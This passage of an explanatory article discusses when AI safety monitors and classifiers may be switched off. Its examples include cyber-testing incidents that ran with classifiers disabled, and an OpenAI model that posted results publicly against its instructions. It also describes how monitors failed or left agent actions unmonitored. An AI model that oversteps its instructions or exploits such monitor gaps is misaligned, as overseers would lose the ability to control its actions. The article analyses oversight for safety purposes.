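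A team can also get some evidence by running its monitors on old transcripts. Anthropic did this with its own incidents, which were separate from AISI's, and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. Its classifiers for autonomous work in Claude Code, a programming tool, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. This monitor relied on the model's own written reasoning, so it was not independent of the model.

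These results suggest that switching off the classifiers removed real protection. But a replay shows only that a monitor would have intervened, not what the model would have done next. Anthropic also knew about these incidents beforehand, so they are a weaker test of its new monitors than cases nobody had seen.

Anthropic's models were not supposed to have internet access during these tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the connection open. Running without classifiers had seemed safe because everyone believed the models were isolated. Testing the connection from inside the environment just before each run might have shown that they were not.

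AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluations after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In a second report published on 23 October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

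Anthropic now sets conditions for partners who want to run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In August OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests to lower safeguards or allow internet access, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and when to stop. So evaluators can still switch classifiers off, but they have to show that something else will contain the model.

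### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI took the opposite approach in 2026, when it paused access to one of its own models until it had better monitors. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published that July, describes the model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the tests before its release had not revealed. In one case it posted results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's internal chat service.

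OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It tested the new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The test is only modest evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI gave no figures and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access.

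When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task well and can often recognise a false alarm faster than anyone else. But the user also wants the task finished and, like any operator, may start to ignore frequent alarms. OpenAI says it is adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less without weakening it. If this means raising the threshold, OpenAI will need to check that the monitor still catches the failures that led to the pause.

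In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company aimed to monitor all workloads in which a model can operate other software. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the expanded system checks every token a model produces and sends anything worrying for further review.

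OpenAI's staff halt a flagged process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's car carried on without emergency braking if the operator did nothing. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions before OpenAI's deadline, so the rule suits processes that can't do much damage in that time.

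A monitor can also miss activity without anyone having decided to switch it off. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works. The public has only a broad summary, because OpenAI kept the full 61-page report private and had the right to redact sensitive information.

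### What the rules require

A company can change its own policies, so it matters whether a regulator would let it switch a monitor off. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning. Dario and colleagues report that the guidance adopts the idea of an operational design domain and stresses the need for out-of-distribution monitoring. It does not ban switching monitors off, but a manufacturer that left such a monitor out would presumably have to convince EASA in some other way that the aircraft was safe. Results on ordinary pictures would not be enough, since the runway detector's out-of-distribution monitor was useful almost entirely on damaged pictures.

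The EU's AI Act is binding law. Three of its articles matter most for monitors on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants:

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, with control measures for those it cannot eliminate.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, notice when it malfunctions and stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

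None of these articles forbids a provider from switching off a particular monitor. But if the provider relies on the monitor to control a risk, or the people overseeing the system need its warnings, the provider would have to show that the system still meets the requirements without it. The provider could do so by using a better monitor or removing the risk. Saving computation would not be a sufficient justification by itself.

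These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Aircraft and cars come under separate safety laws, so the three articles would not directly govern a runway detector or a car's emergency braking.

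The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company does this for models it has released. In some cases it also covers models the company uses only internally, where the risk is that a model might get around the company's oversight. A developer could therefore have to account for a weak internal monitor even if no customer ever used the model.

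### Permission and evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present this kind of justification in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover monitoring before large training runs continue. A tester who wants to run a model without classifiers for a week could write a much shorter one, giving the evidence that the model cannot reach outside systems and naming the people who will watch it and can stop it.

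*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that evidence about one configuration cannot be assumed to hold after a material change. It also warns that human intervention offers limited protection if the operators lack the information, time or authority to act. AISI's staff had the authority to stop the July runs and did so quickly, but for up to three days they did not know anything was wrong.

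The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" recording which version and configuration ran, who approved it and what changed. If a tester discovers months later that an environment was open to the internet, the receipts would show which runs this affected. Anthropic had to search millions of transcripts for signs of internet access.

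The person who approves a request to switch off a monitor should not be the one who most wants it off. Evaluators, for example, want a clear measure of the model's abilities, and research teams want their training runs to finish. Large developers already have more independent bodies for major safety decisions. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's safety councils, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Such bodies are too slow to judge every false alarm, but they could set the conditions under which staff may lower a safeguard.

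A useful condition would be to end permission when the model changes. Under that condition, AISI would have had to reconsider open internet access before testing Mythos 5.
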